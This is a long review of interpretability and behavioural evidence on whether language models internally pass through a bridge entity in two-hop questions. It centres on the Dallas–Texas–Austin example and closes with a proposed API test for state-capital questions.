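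## In models open to inspection, do correct answers pass through the intermediate entity?

Greenblatt and Subramani could see only the answers of the commercial models they tested. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record the hidden states that lead to each answer and check whether it represented Texas before answering "Austin".

Such a check can show that the bridge entity is decodable, meaning that some method can extract "Texas" from a hidden state, or that it is causally used, meaning that replacing Texas with California inside the model would change the answer to match. A bridge entity can be decodable but unused, because a model processing "Dallas" probably retrieves many facts about the city, including its state, whatever the question asks. A model can also use a bridge entity in a form that the decoding method misses.

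### How Patchscopes works

Much of the evidence comes from Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name. Unlike the logit lens, it inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model continue from there. To look for Texas in the Dallas question, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and save the hidden state at "Dallas" after, say, layer 8.
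2. Run the model on a second prompt, which lists short descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a placeholder, "x".
3. Replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one, at a chosen layer.
4. Let the model write on. If it continues with "Texas: Texas is a state in the US", the saved state probably encoded Texas.

The method works in early layers, where the logit lens mostly fails. For instance, Ghandeharioun and colleagues followed the last word of "Alexander the Great" through a model's layers. The descriptions were first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and finally of Alexander.

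Its main weakness is that the layers after the insertion can add information that the saved state did not contain. Suppose the state encodes only Dallas. The model might then write "Dallas is a city in Texas", and a program that searches the output for "Texas" would wrongly count this as a success.

### Where the two hops appear

Biran and colleagues applied Patchscopes to six Llama and Pythia models. They compared questions each model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts. The table shows how often they found the bridge entity at the end of the head entity ("Dallas") and the correct answer at the end of the prompt ("is").

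| Model | Bridge found, right answers | Bridge found, wrong answers | Answer found, right answers | Answer found, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 73% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 71% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 74% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 86% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 80% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 77% | 52% |

On average across the six models, the bridge entity was decodable for 60% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones. The gap was much larger for the answer entity, which was decodable for 77% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones. Most errors therefore seem to arise after the first hop.

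These percentages could be too low or too high. Patchscopes missed the answer in 14–29% of the cases where the model went on to give it, so it must miss some bridge entities too. But the researchers tried every pair of layers and sampled three continuations for each, or about 3,000 continuations per question in a 32-layer model. With so many attempts, a common name can turn up by chance. Running the same search on states from unrelated questions would show how often this happens.

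The model also has to carry the bridge entity from "Dallas" to the last token of the prompt. To test whether it does, Biran and colleagues blocked attention between those two tokens, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They also used two decoding methods to look for the bridge entity at the last token. For 78–97% of correct answers, blocking attention changed the answer or at least one method found the bridge entity, mostly in the middle layers.

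Blocking attention is a causal test, but it cannot show whether the answer passed through the bridge entity. If the model had stored a direct link from Dallas to Austin, that information would also have to travel from "Dallas" to the last token, so the block would stop it.

### Feeding late states back into early layers

If a model identifies Texas only in a late layer, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about its capital. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer, and continued the computation from there. This lets the model use its earlier layers again, a little like the looped designs described above.

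For 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. In an earlier experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, patching also raised accuracy on a set of two-step questions from 20% to 50%, compared with 36% when the model used a chain of thought.

The 66% is an upper limit, because an error counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and nobody knows in advance which one will work. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since Dai and colleagues found in a similar search that other disturbances of the hidden state helped much less.

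The evidence only partly supports the idea that the first hop comes too late when models answer wrongly. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became decodable at layer 8.9 on average for right answers and layer 11.9 for wrong ones. Four of the six models showed such a delay, but in one it was only 0.2 layers. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

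In all four Llama models, back-patching worked better at the last token than at the head entity, which again suggests that the second hop fails more often. But a late state at the last token may already contain a weak version of the answer. Feeding that state back into an earlier layer could strengthen the answer without the model looking up any fact, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the model needed more layers to process the bridge entity.

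### Country questions and year questions

If correct answers depend on the bridge entity, it should be easier to find inside the model for the kinds of question that models answer well. SOCRATES is a good test of this because models scored much higher on its questions when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year. Yang and colleagues ran Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, using SOCRATES questions for which the model could recall both facts, and found the bridge entity more often when it was a country.

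The usual second prompt describes Syria, which might lead the model to name countries, so they replaced Syria with the video game StarCraft. They regard their figures as a lower bound because decoding succeeds only when the state represents the entity clearly.

The scoring may still have favoured countries, because it accepted the bridge entity anywhere in the output. Most country questions start from a university, and a short description of one is likely to mention its country, while most year questions start from a person, whose short description often leaves out the birth year, as in the prompt's own example, "Leonardo DiCaprio is an American actor". Some of the difference could therefore come from descriptions of the head entity. The result fits the idea that accuracy is higher when the model represents the bridge entity internally, but it compares only two kinds of question in one model.

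### When the answer appears first

The strongest evidence against a fixed sequence of hops comes from Liu and colleagues, who used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions from *MQuAKE*. For questions the models answered correctly, they found the earliest layer at which they could decode the first bridge entity from the head entity's position, and compared it with the earliest layer at which they could decode the final answer from the last token's position. The table gives the results for Llama 3.

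| Hops | First bridge entity (average layer) | Final answer (average layer) | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 70% |

On four-hop questions, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity on average, which should be impossible if the model works through the hops in order. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity came first on average, but the answer came first in more than a third of the individual cases where both entities were decodable (last column). "First Texas, then Austin" therefore describes the usual order, with many apparent exceptions.

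Some of these exceptions may be noise. In the earliest layers, Patchscopes often produces near-random text that mentions well-known countries and cities, which are also common answers. To check this, the researchers discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The answer still came first on four-hop questions, but its lead shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 when they filtered each question's outputs separately, and to 0.2 when they filtered across the whole dataset.

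The averages for GPT-J do not show the same reversal. On the four-hop questions it answered correctly, of which there were only 42, the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.4 on average and the answer at layer 9.5. The evidence that the answer appears before the first bridge entity on average therefore comes from only one model.

### Recalling many facts, then selecting one

In Liu and colleagues' explanation, which they call recall-and-extract, early layers retrieve many related facts and later attention layers select from them. In the Dallas question, Austin could therefore be among the retrieved facts before the model has finished identifying Texas.

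In this account, several routes contribute to the same answer:

P(answer) = P(stepwise route) × P(answer | stepwise route) + P(direct recall) × P(answer | direct recall) + other routes

If a model gives Austin a probability of 80%, then under the formula nearly all of that could come from the stepwise route, or nearly all from direct recall. Neither the final probability nor the order in which the entities become decodable can show which route contributed more.

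The researchers therefore tested whether the early answer matters. They added random noise to the head entity and recorded the disturbed hidden states. Then they ran the original question again, replacing one normal state with its disturbed version, and measured the effect:

effect = P(correct answer, normal run) − P(correct answer, one state replaced)

If replacing the early state at the last token lowered Austin from 80% to 50%, for example, the effect would be 0.3.

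In GPT-J, replacing early states at the last few tokens had more effect than replacing states at the head entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacing states at the last tokens had much less effect than replacing them at the head entity, even though this was the model in which the early answers came first on average. Llama 3 may often have a decodable answer in its early layers that contributes little to its final output.

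Even the result for GPT-J doesn't show that the model used an early version of the answer. Each replacement disturbed everything the state contained about the head entity, of which the answer may have been only a small part. Liu and colleagues call their interpretation of these early signals a hypothesis.

### Intermediate answers in much larger models

Apart from Llama 3 70B, the models discussed so far are small by current standards. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines the computation at filler tokens in two far larger open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion). Greenblatt's tests of commercial models could not show this computation.

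The two-hop questions ask for a letter in a name without giving the name. For example, one asks for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, so the model has to find Chandigarh and then its last letter. Other questions ask about the name of the element with a given atomic number. Adding filler between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 61% to 70% in DeepSeek and from 69% to 75% in Kimi.

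The researchers applied the logit lens to the filler tokens, subtracted each word's average score across questions, and added up what was left. For correctly answered questions, the name of the city or element was among the top two words in 67% of cases for DeepSeek and 62% for Kimi. They counted Chinese names as well as English ones because both models often represent concepts in Chinese.

When a Claude Sonnet model read the top 50 words and guessed the intermediate, the figures rose to 93% and 90%. The lower figures are safer evidence, because Sonnet could supply "Chandigarh" from its own knowledge if the list included "Haryana". Brauer and colleagues tested for this by removing the true intermediates from the list. Sonnet's success fell greatly, but they ran that control only on sums of two atomic numbers.

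As in the smaller models, the intermediate was often present when the answer was wrong. The table shows how often the intermediate was among the top two words when the prompt contained ten dots.

| Question | DeepSeek, right | DeepSeek, wrong | Kimi, right | Kimi, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in a capital's name | 58% | 48% | 57% | 42% |
| Letter in an element's name | 77% | 84% | 68% | 65% |

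For capitals, some errors probably happened because the model did not find the city. For elements, there was no consistent difference, so most of those errors must have some other cause, such as failing to pick out the right letter. But each figure for wrong answers about elements covers fewer than 50 questions.

The errors were clearest in the sums, where DeepSeek had recalled both facts but had not added them. When it got the sum of two atomic numbers wrong, those two numbers were the top two decoded numbers in 55% of cases, compared with 34% when it was correct. The sum was among the top two in only 2% of the wrong cases, compared with 22% of the correct ones.

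### Do the filler tokens affect the answer?

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether DeepSeek used the information they had decoded. For pairs of similar questions, they copied the cached states of the filler tokens from one question to the other. For instance, two questions might ask for different people's ages at death, each plus 93. If the model relies on the filler tokens, copying their states should push its answer towards the sum for the other person.

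With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and it became the model's answer 13% of the time. The transplanted states therefore affect the answer. But they could contain the finished sum as well as the age, so this test doesn't show that the model used the age as an intermediate step.

A more specific experiment tested sums of two atomic numbers, using paired questions that shared one element and differed in the other. The researchers identified the 12 of 53 filler positions where they could most often decode the number that differed. Transplanting only these 12 had 93% as much effect on the ranking as transplanting all 53, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. However, the model fully switched to the other question's answer in only 4% of cases.

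They did not run these transplants on the two-hop letter questions. The sums require the model to recall one or two facts and then add, and a third set of transplants used equations whose numbers were all in the prompt. None of these tasks required the model to recall a fact about something it had just recalled. For two-hop questions in DeepSeek and Kimi, there is good evidence that the intermediate answer can be decoded, but no direct test of whether the model uses it.

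### Which experiments changed the bridge entity itself?

The most specific causal test replaces one bridge entity with another and checks whether the answer changes to match, as Anthropic did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *MicroLens* (2026) gives a small example in Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. Replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The other interventions in the table are less specific.

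| Experiment | Two-hop questions? | What changed inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attention (Biran and colleagues) | Yes | Everything passing from the head entity to the last token |
| Back-patching (Biran and colleagues) | Yes | The layer that receives a whole hidden state |
| Noise (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, and longer chains | Everything a state holds about the head entity |
| Filler transplants (Brauer and colleagues) | No | The cached states of filler tokens |
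| Texas swapped for California (*MicroLens*) | Yes | The bridge entity |

*MicroLens* also shows how much decoding depends on the method. On 25 questions about US state capitals, the Jacobian lens could identify the state at the city's name from about layer 7, but the logit lens only from layer 22 of 34. A researcher who looked for Texas at layer 15 with the logit lens would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had not yet retrieved it.

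### What accuracy predicts about the route

Khandelwal and Pavlick found only a weak relationship between accuracy and internal steps. Across 12 tasks in Llama 3 3B, accuracy accounted for 22% of the variation in how clearly the intermediate answer appeared inside the model (r² = 0.22).

The arrangement of the model's embeddings was a much better predictor of how often the intermediate appeared. For each task, the researchers checked whether a single fixed shift could turn the model's input embedding of the starting item into its output embedding of the answer. The intermediate rarely appeared where one shift worked well for many items, and how well the shift worked accounted for 65% of the variation in how often the intermediate appeared. This suggests the model has learned a task such as "birth year of the film's director" as if it were one relation.

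For 82% of individual questions, the intermediate entity was also either very clear or almost absent. A single task's score can therefore combine two-step and direct answers. An intervention inside the model also supported this distinction.

High accuracy on a kind of question that limits shortcuts, such as the country questions in SOCRATES, is a reasonable sign that the model can represent the bridge entity. For a single question, accuracy says much less. Suppose a model gets half of its two-hop questions right, and take the average rates that Biran and colleagues found, 60% for right answers and 55% for wrong ones. Finding the bridge entity would then raise the chance that the answer is correct from 50% to just 52%:

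0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.55) ≈ 0.52

Low accuracy is especially misleading about the first hop, because a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model found the bridge entity.

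## How far do the behavioural results support or weaken the Dallas claim?

Anthropic's account of the Dallas prompt contains claims of different strength. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that, "in this example", Claude 3.5 Haiku performs genuine two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut. In their introduction, they claim more broadly that the model "routinely" takes several reasoning steps internally. But they also call their cases "existence proofs" and write that they suspect similar mechanisms elsewhere, though they cannot guarantee them.

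It helps to separate four claims:

| Name | Claim |
|---|---|
| Representation | On this prompt, Haiku represents Texas. |
| Influence | That representation makes "Austin" more likely. |
| Main route | More of the support for "Austin" comes through Texas than through a direct link from Dallas. |
| General | Haiku usually answers two-hop questions by combining facts in this way. |

The representation and influence claims could both be true even if the main-route and general claims were false.

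### What behaviour can show about each claim

Question-and-answer tests have little bearing on the claim that Haiku internally represents Texas when it answers the two-hop prompt. The claim would be hard to believe if Haiku could not name the state containing Dallas however the question was worded. But naming the state when asked shows only that Haiku knows the fact.

Wrong answers that name the bridge entity would be more informative. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small open models on 20 two-hop chains. The models got nearly all the individual facts right but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. They typically erred by answering with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. If Haiku sometimes answered "Texas" to the Dallas question, it would probably have found the state and then failed at the second hop, although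 it might also have misread the question as asking for the state. Such answers must be very rare on this prompt, since Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%.

A behavioural test of the influence claim would need to change which state Haiku places Dallas in and check whether its answer changes to match. The nearest substitute is the false-belief test, run on other cities that Haiku already places in the wrong state. If Haiku named the capital of the wrong state, one could expect its answer about Dallas to depend on where it places Dallas. If it named the capital of the city's actual state, that would count against the claim, but only by analogy. Anthropic's swap of Texas for California inside the model is much more direct evidence.

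Lindsey and colleagues stop short of claiming that the two-step route is the main one. They write that it "coexists" with the shortcut, but also that the replacement model's answer of Austin "hinges on a chain of several intermediate computational steps". Behavioural evidence would count against the main-route claim if Haiku did much worse on towns that seldom appear in text with their state's capital, even when it could correctly name the state. If it did as well on those towns as on others, the two-step route would be strong enough to produce the answer by itself. Neither result would show which route contributes more for Dallas, where both are available.

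Behavioural results matter most for the general claim, because that claim covers many questions and a tester can ask thousands. Attribution graphs now cover more questions, but the 100 questions in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* all asked for a capital. Those graphs extend the Dallas finding to other places, but not to other kinds of fact.

### How much a correct answer is worth

A result supports one explanation over another if it is more probable under that explanation. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable:

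likelihood ratio = P(result if the model combines facts) ÷ P(result if it does not)

Updating on a result means multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two explanations. If a model that combines facts would answer the Dallas question correctly 95% of the time, and a model with a stored link would do so 90% of the time, the ratio for "Austin" is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. That answer would raise a 50% estimate that the model combines facts to about 51%.

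A model has no stored link between an invented person and the answer to a two-hop question, so it must either combine facts or guess. Suppose a model that combines facts answers such questions correctly 32% of the time, and a model that guesses, 8% of the time. A correct answer is then four times as likely from a model that combines facts, so observing one would raise the probability that a model does so from 50% to 80%.

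These percentages are made up, but the second pair is close to real results. In the semi-synthetic experiment by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was a little under a third of what it would have been if the model had combined the facts perfectly, and Shi found that the model could get 8% right by guessing.

The difference grows with the number of questions. If the answers are independent, getting 20 out of 20 questions right about well-known cities multiplies the odds by about 3, which is less than the effect of one correct answer about an invented person. Getting only 6 out of 20 right about invented people has a much larger effect:

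4⁶ × 0.74¹⁴ ≈ 60

Here 0.74 is the ratio for a wrong answer, 0.68 ÷ 0.92. So a score of 30% can be far stronger evidence of latent reasoning than a score of 100%. The figure of 60 is too high for most real tests, because a model that guesses may repeat the same popular name, in which case its answers are not independent.

### Do low average scores refute the graph?

A sceptic could argue that models rarely combine facts without writing them down, so Haiku probably didn't do so for Dallas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a related model, had a latent composability of only 8.4% on SOCRATES, and Haiku did very badly on questions whose intermediate answer is a number, such as Tesla's age at death.

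This argument fails against the representation and influence claims, because a claim about one prompt is compatible with a low average over other prompts. Yang and colleagues, who built SOCRATES, found cases where a model appeared to combine facts even though its average was low. They identified 110 two-hop questions for which the open model OLMo 7B gave both single facts correctly at some point in its training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered only 13 of these two-hop questions correctly at any point. For 12 of those 13, it began giving the single facts correctly before it began answering the two-hop question, as one would expect if it had combined them.

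The SOCRATES average comes mostly from questions whose intermediate answer is a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% on those whose intermediate answer is a country, which is much more like the state in the Dallas question.

Low averages make a two-step route for Dallas seem less likely before anyone looks inside the model, but strong evidence from the prompt itself can outweigh them. Suppose someone concluded from the averages that a model combines facts on only one question in ten, which makes the odds 9 to 1 against. Suppose also that the successful swap from Austin to Sacramento is 50 times more probable if Haiku uses Texas than if it doesn't. The odds then become 50 to 9 in favour, a probability of about 85%.

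The same scores are a real problem for the general claim. If Haiku knows both facts behind most of the number questions and still gets them wrong, it does not "routinely" combine facts across all kinds of question. Missing knowledge may explain some of the failures, however.

A narrower claim, that Haiku can usually combine facts when the bridge is a well-known place, would still hold. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the compositionality gap in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task. Across tasks, how often the model knew all the single facts did not correlate with how often it also answered the combined question (r² = 0.00). Claims about two-hop reasoning therefore need to specify the kind of question.

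### Does success elsewhere confirm the graph?

Language models have combined facts in carefully controlled tests, but this does not show that Haiku did so for Dallas, because a model that can combine facts may not always do so. Balesni and colleagues invented people so that their models could not use a direct link, whereas Haiku has a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Their successful experiment also used a different model, so it does not establish that Haiku can combine facts.

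Tests on unfamiliar combinations may be an especially poor guide to how models handle familiar ones. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models handle well-represented combinations as single relations and work step by step on the others. If so, a model may well go directly from a major city to its state's capital.

They present this as a hypothesis, and their prompts usually left out the names of the relations to avoid favouring the two-step route. The Dallas prompt names both relations, so it may make Haiku more likely to go through Texas.

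Models' success on other two-hop questions removes one reason to distrust the graph. Anyone who thought the two-hop curse was a fundamental limit could reasonably have suspected that the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin was an artefact of Anthropic's method. Balesni and colleagues no longer believe in such a limit, and they now cite the Haiku graph as an example of true two-hop circuits operating beside shortcuts. They treat it as a separate finding and do not infer it from their own results.

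### How two routes can explain both success and failure

A model with a direct route and a two-step route can do very well on familiar questions and very badly on unusual ones. A simple formula shows how:

accuracy = d + (1 − d) × s

Here d is the share of questions that a stored link answers correctly, and s is the share of the remaining questions that the two-step route gets right. Suppose a model has stored links for 90% of familiar questions and its two-step route works 10% of the time:

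0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.91

The model's accuracy is only 10% on unusual questions, for which it has no stored links. A different model could match its score on familiar questions for a different reason.

| Model | d on familiar questions | s | Accuracy, familiar questions | Accuracy, no stored links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies mostly on stored links | 0.90 | 0.10 | 91% | 10% |
| Has a strong two-step route | 0.40 | 0.85 | 91% | 85% |

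Familiar questions can't distinguish these models, but questions without stored links can.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* describes an extreme case of such a collapse, in which small models were asked about people they had learned about only through single facts. Even when a model correctly named such a person's friend and gave the friend's birthday, it failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend in a single question. The friend was one of 100,000 people, so identifying the bridge entity only roughly did not help. In the formula, both d and s were close to zero for these questions.

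The example above keeps s constant, but the gap between countries and years on SOCRATES suggests that s depends on the kind of question. Haiku's low score on number questions is therefore an estimate of s for numbers only, and s for states could be much higher.

The formula also describes accuracy, not the route the model took. It counts every question with a working link under d, including those that the two-step route would have answered correctly too. In the Dallas graph, both routes support "Austin" at the same time, so a high d would not refute the influence claim. Dividing the process into separate routes is a simplification as well. For 18% of the individual questions that Khandelwal and Pavlick examined, the intermediate entity was neither very clear nor almost absent.

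### A test that needs only questions and answers

The existing methods could be combined into a test of state-capital questions through an API, the interface that lets programs send prompts to a company's model. A tester would:

1. Choose several hundred US towns, from large cities to villages, leaving out names that many states share, such as Springfield, and names that contain a state's name. Count how often each town appears in public web text with its state's capital.
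2. Ask which state each town is in, using several wordings, and ask for the capital of every state. Separate the towns that the model always places correctly from those it always places in the same wrong state and those on which its answers vary.
3. Ask for the capital of the state containing each town, and require the answer alone. Exclude replies that name the state before the capital, but record replies that name only the state.
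4. Repeat the question with the town deleted ("The capital of the state is") and with the whole description deleted ("The capital is"). Yang and colleagues made both kinds of deletion for SOCRATES.

Tests need several wordings of each question because small changes in wording affect the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Gemma-3-1B answered 11 of the 20 chains correctly with each of two wordings. For only 9 chains did it answer both wordings and both single-fact questions correctly.

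The expected results depend on how the model finds its answers:

| Question | Combines two facts | Uses stored links | Guesses from the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known city | Right capital | Right capital | A famous capital |
| Obscure town, state known | Usually the right capital | Right less often when town and capital rarely appear together | The same famous capital |
| Town the model places in the wrong state | Capital of the wrong state | True capital, or an unrelated error | The same famous capital |
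| Town whose state the model can't name | Rarely right | Sometimes right | The same famous capital |
| Town deleted | Loses the right answer | Loses the right answer | Same answer as before |

Towns that the model places in the wrong state would provide the best evidence. Suppose a model that combines facts gives the wrong state's capital 60% of the time, and a model with stored links does so 3% of the time. Each such answer would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of combining facts, five times that of a correct answer about an invented person in the earlier example. The tester would also need the control from the El Paso example, using nearby towns that the model places correctly.

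Results for obscure towns are harder to interpret because a fall in accuracy could mean either that the model lacks stored links or that it recalls the state too weakly to use it in a second step. The tester should therefore compare well-known and obscure towns that the model places in the right state equally often.

Correct answers about towns whose state the model can't name would suggest stored links. Chen and colleagues found a possible parallel in arithmetic, where nearly all the GPT-3 and GPT-4 models they tested gave correct final answers slightly more often than consistent ones. Some of the correct answers must therefore not have followed from the answers the models gave when tested on each step separately. The models may have reached those answers another way, or they may just have done worse on the separate questions.

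A real model would probably give mixed results, such as naming the capital of the wrong state for half the towns it misplaces and the true capital for a quarter. That would suggest both routes matter for state capitals. Strong evidence that the model combines facts would support the general claim for questions of this kind and, by analogy, the influence claim for Dallas. It still couldn't show how much of the answer "Austin" came through Texas on Anthropic's prompt.

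### Can anyone still run it on Claude 3.5 Haiku?

No published test of this kind appears to cover Claude 3.5 Haiku. SOCRATES has the deleted-entity prompts and single-fact checks, but Yang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than Haiku. The number questions that Haiku did so badly on don't involve obscure towns or false beliefs.

Most outsiders can no longer run the test either. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku on 19 February 2026, and requests to it now fail (Anthropic, *Model deprecations*). Two cloud companies planned to offer the model for a few more months, Amazon until 19 June 2026 (AWS, *Model lifecycle*) and Google until 5 July 2026 (Google Cloud, *Model deprecations (MaaS)*). After a model's end date, Amazon's customers can use it only if they have a private arrangement with its developer (AWS, *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*).

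Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again. It also acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they need for comparative studies. For now, Anthropic would have to run the test itself or give someone else access.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic recommends as the replacement, was still available in early December 2026. Anthropic had guaranteed the model only until 15 October, so the company could announce a retirement date at any time, with at least 60 days' notice. Testers can still set Haiku 4.5's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, through older versions of the API but not the newest one.

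Haiku 4.5 is a useful substitute for the older model because Anthropic's researchers have already swapped intermediate entities inside it, succeeding in about half the trials. A behavioural test could show whether Haiku 4.5's own errors about states also carry through to its two-hop answers, although the result would not apply directly to the older model.

An open model would allow a closer comparison between behavioural and internal evidence, and no company can withdraw copies that researchers have already downloaded. In Gemma 2 2B, researchers have already found an internal Texas step and swapped one state for another. A model that small probably places many towns in the wrong state, which would give a tester plenty of errors to use. The tester could then swap the states internally for the same towns. If the behavioural test works, the swaps should succeed most often for towns where Gemma's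 two-hop answers match the state in which it places them, even if that state is wrong.
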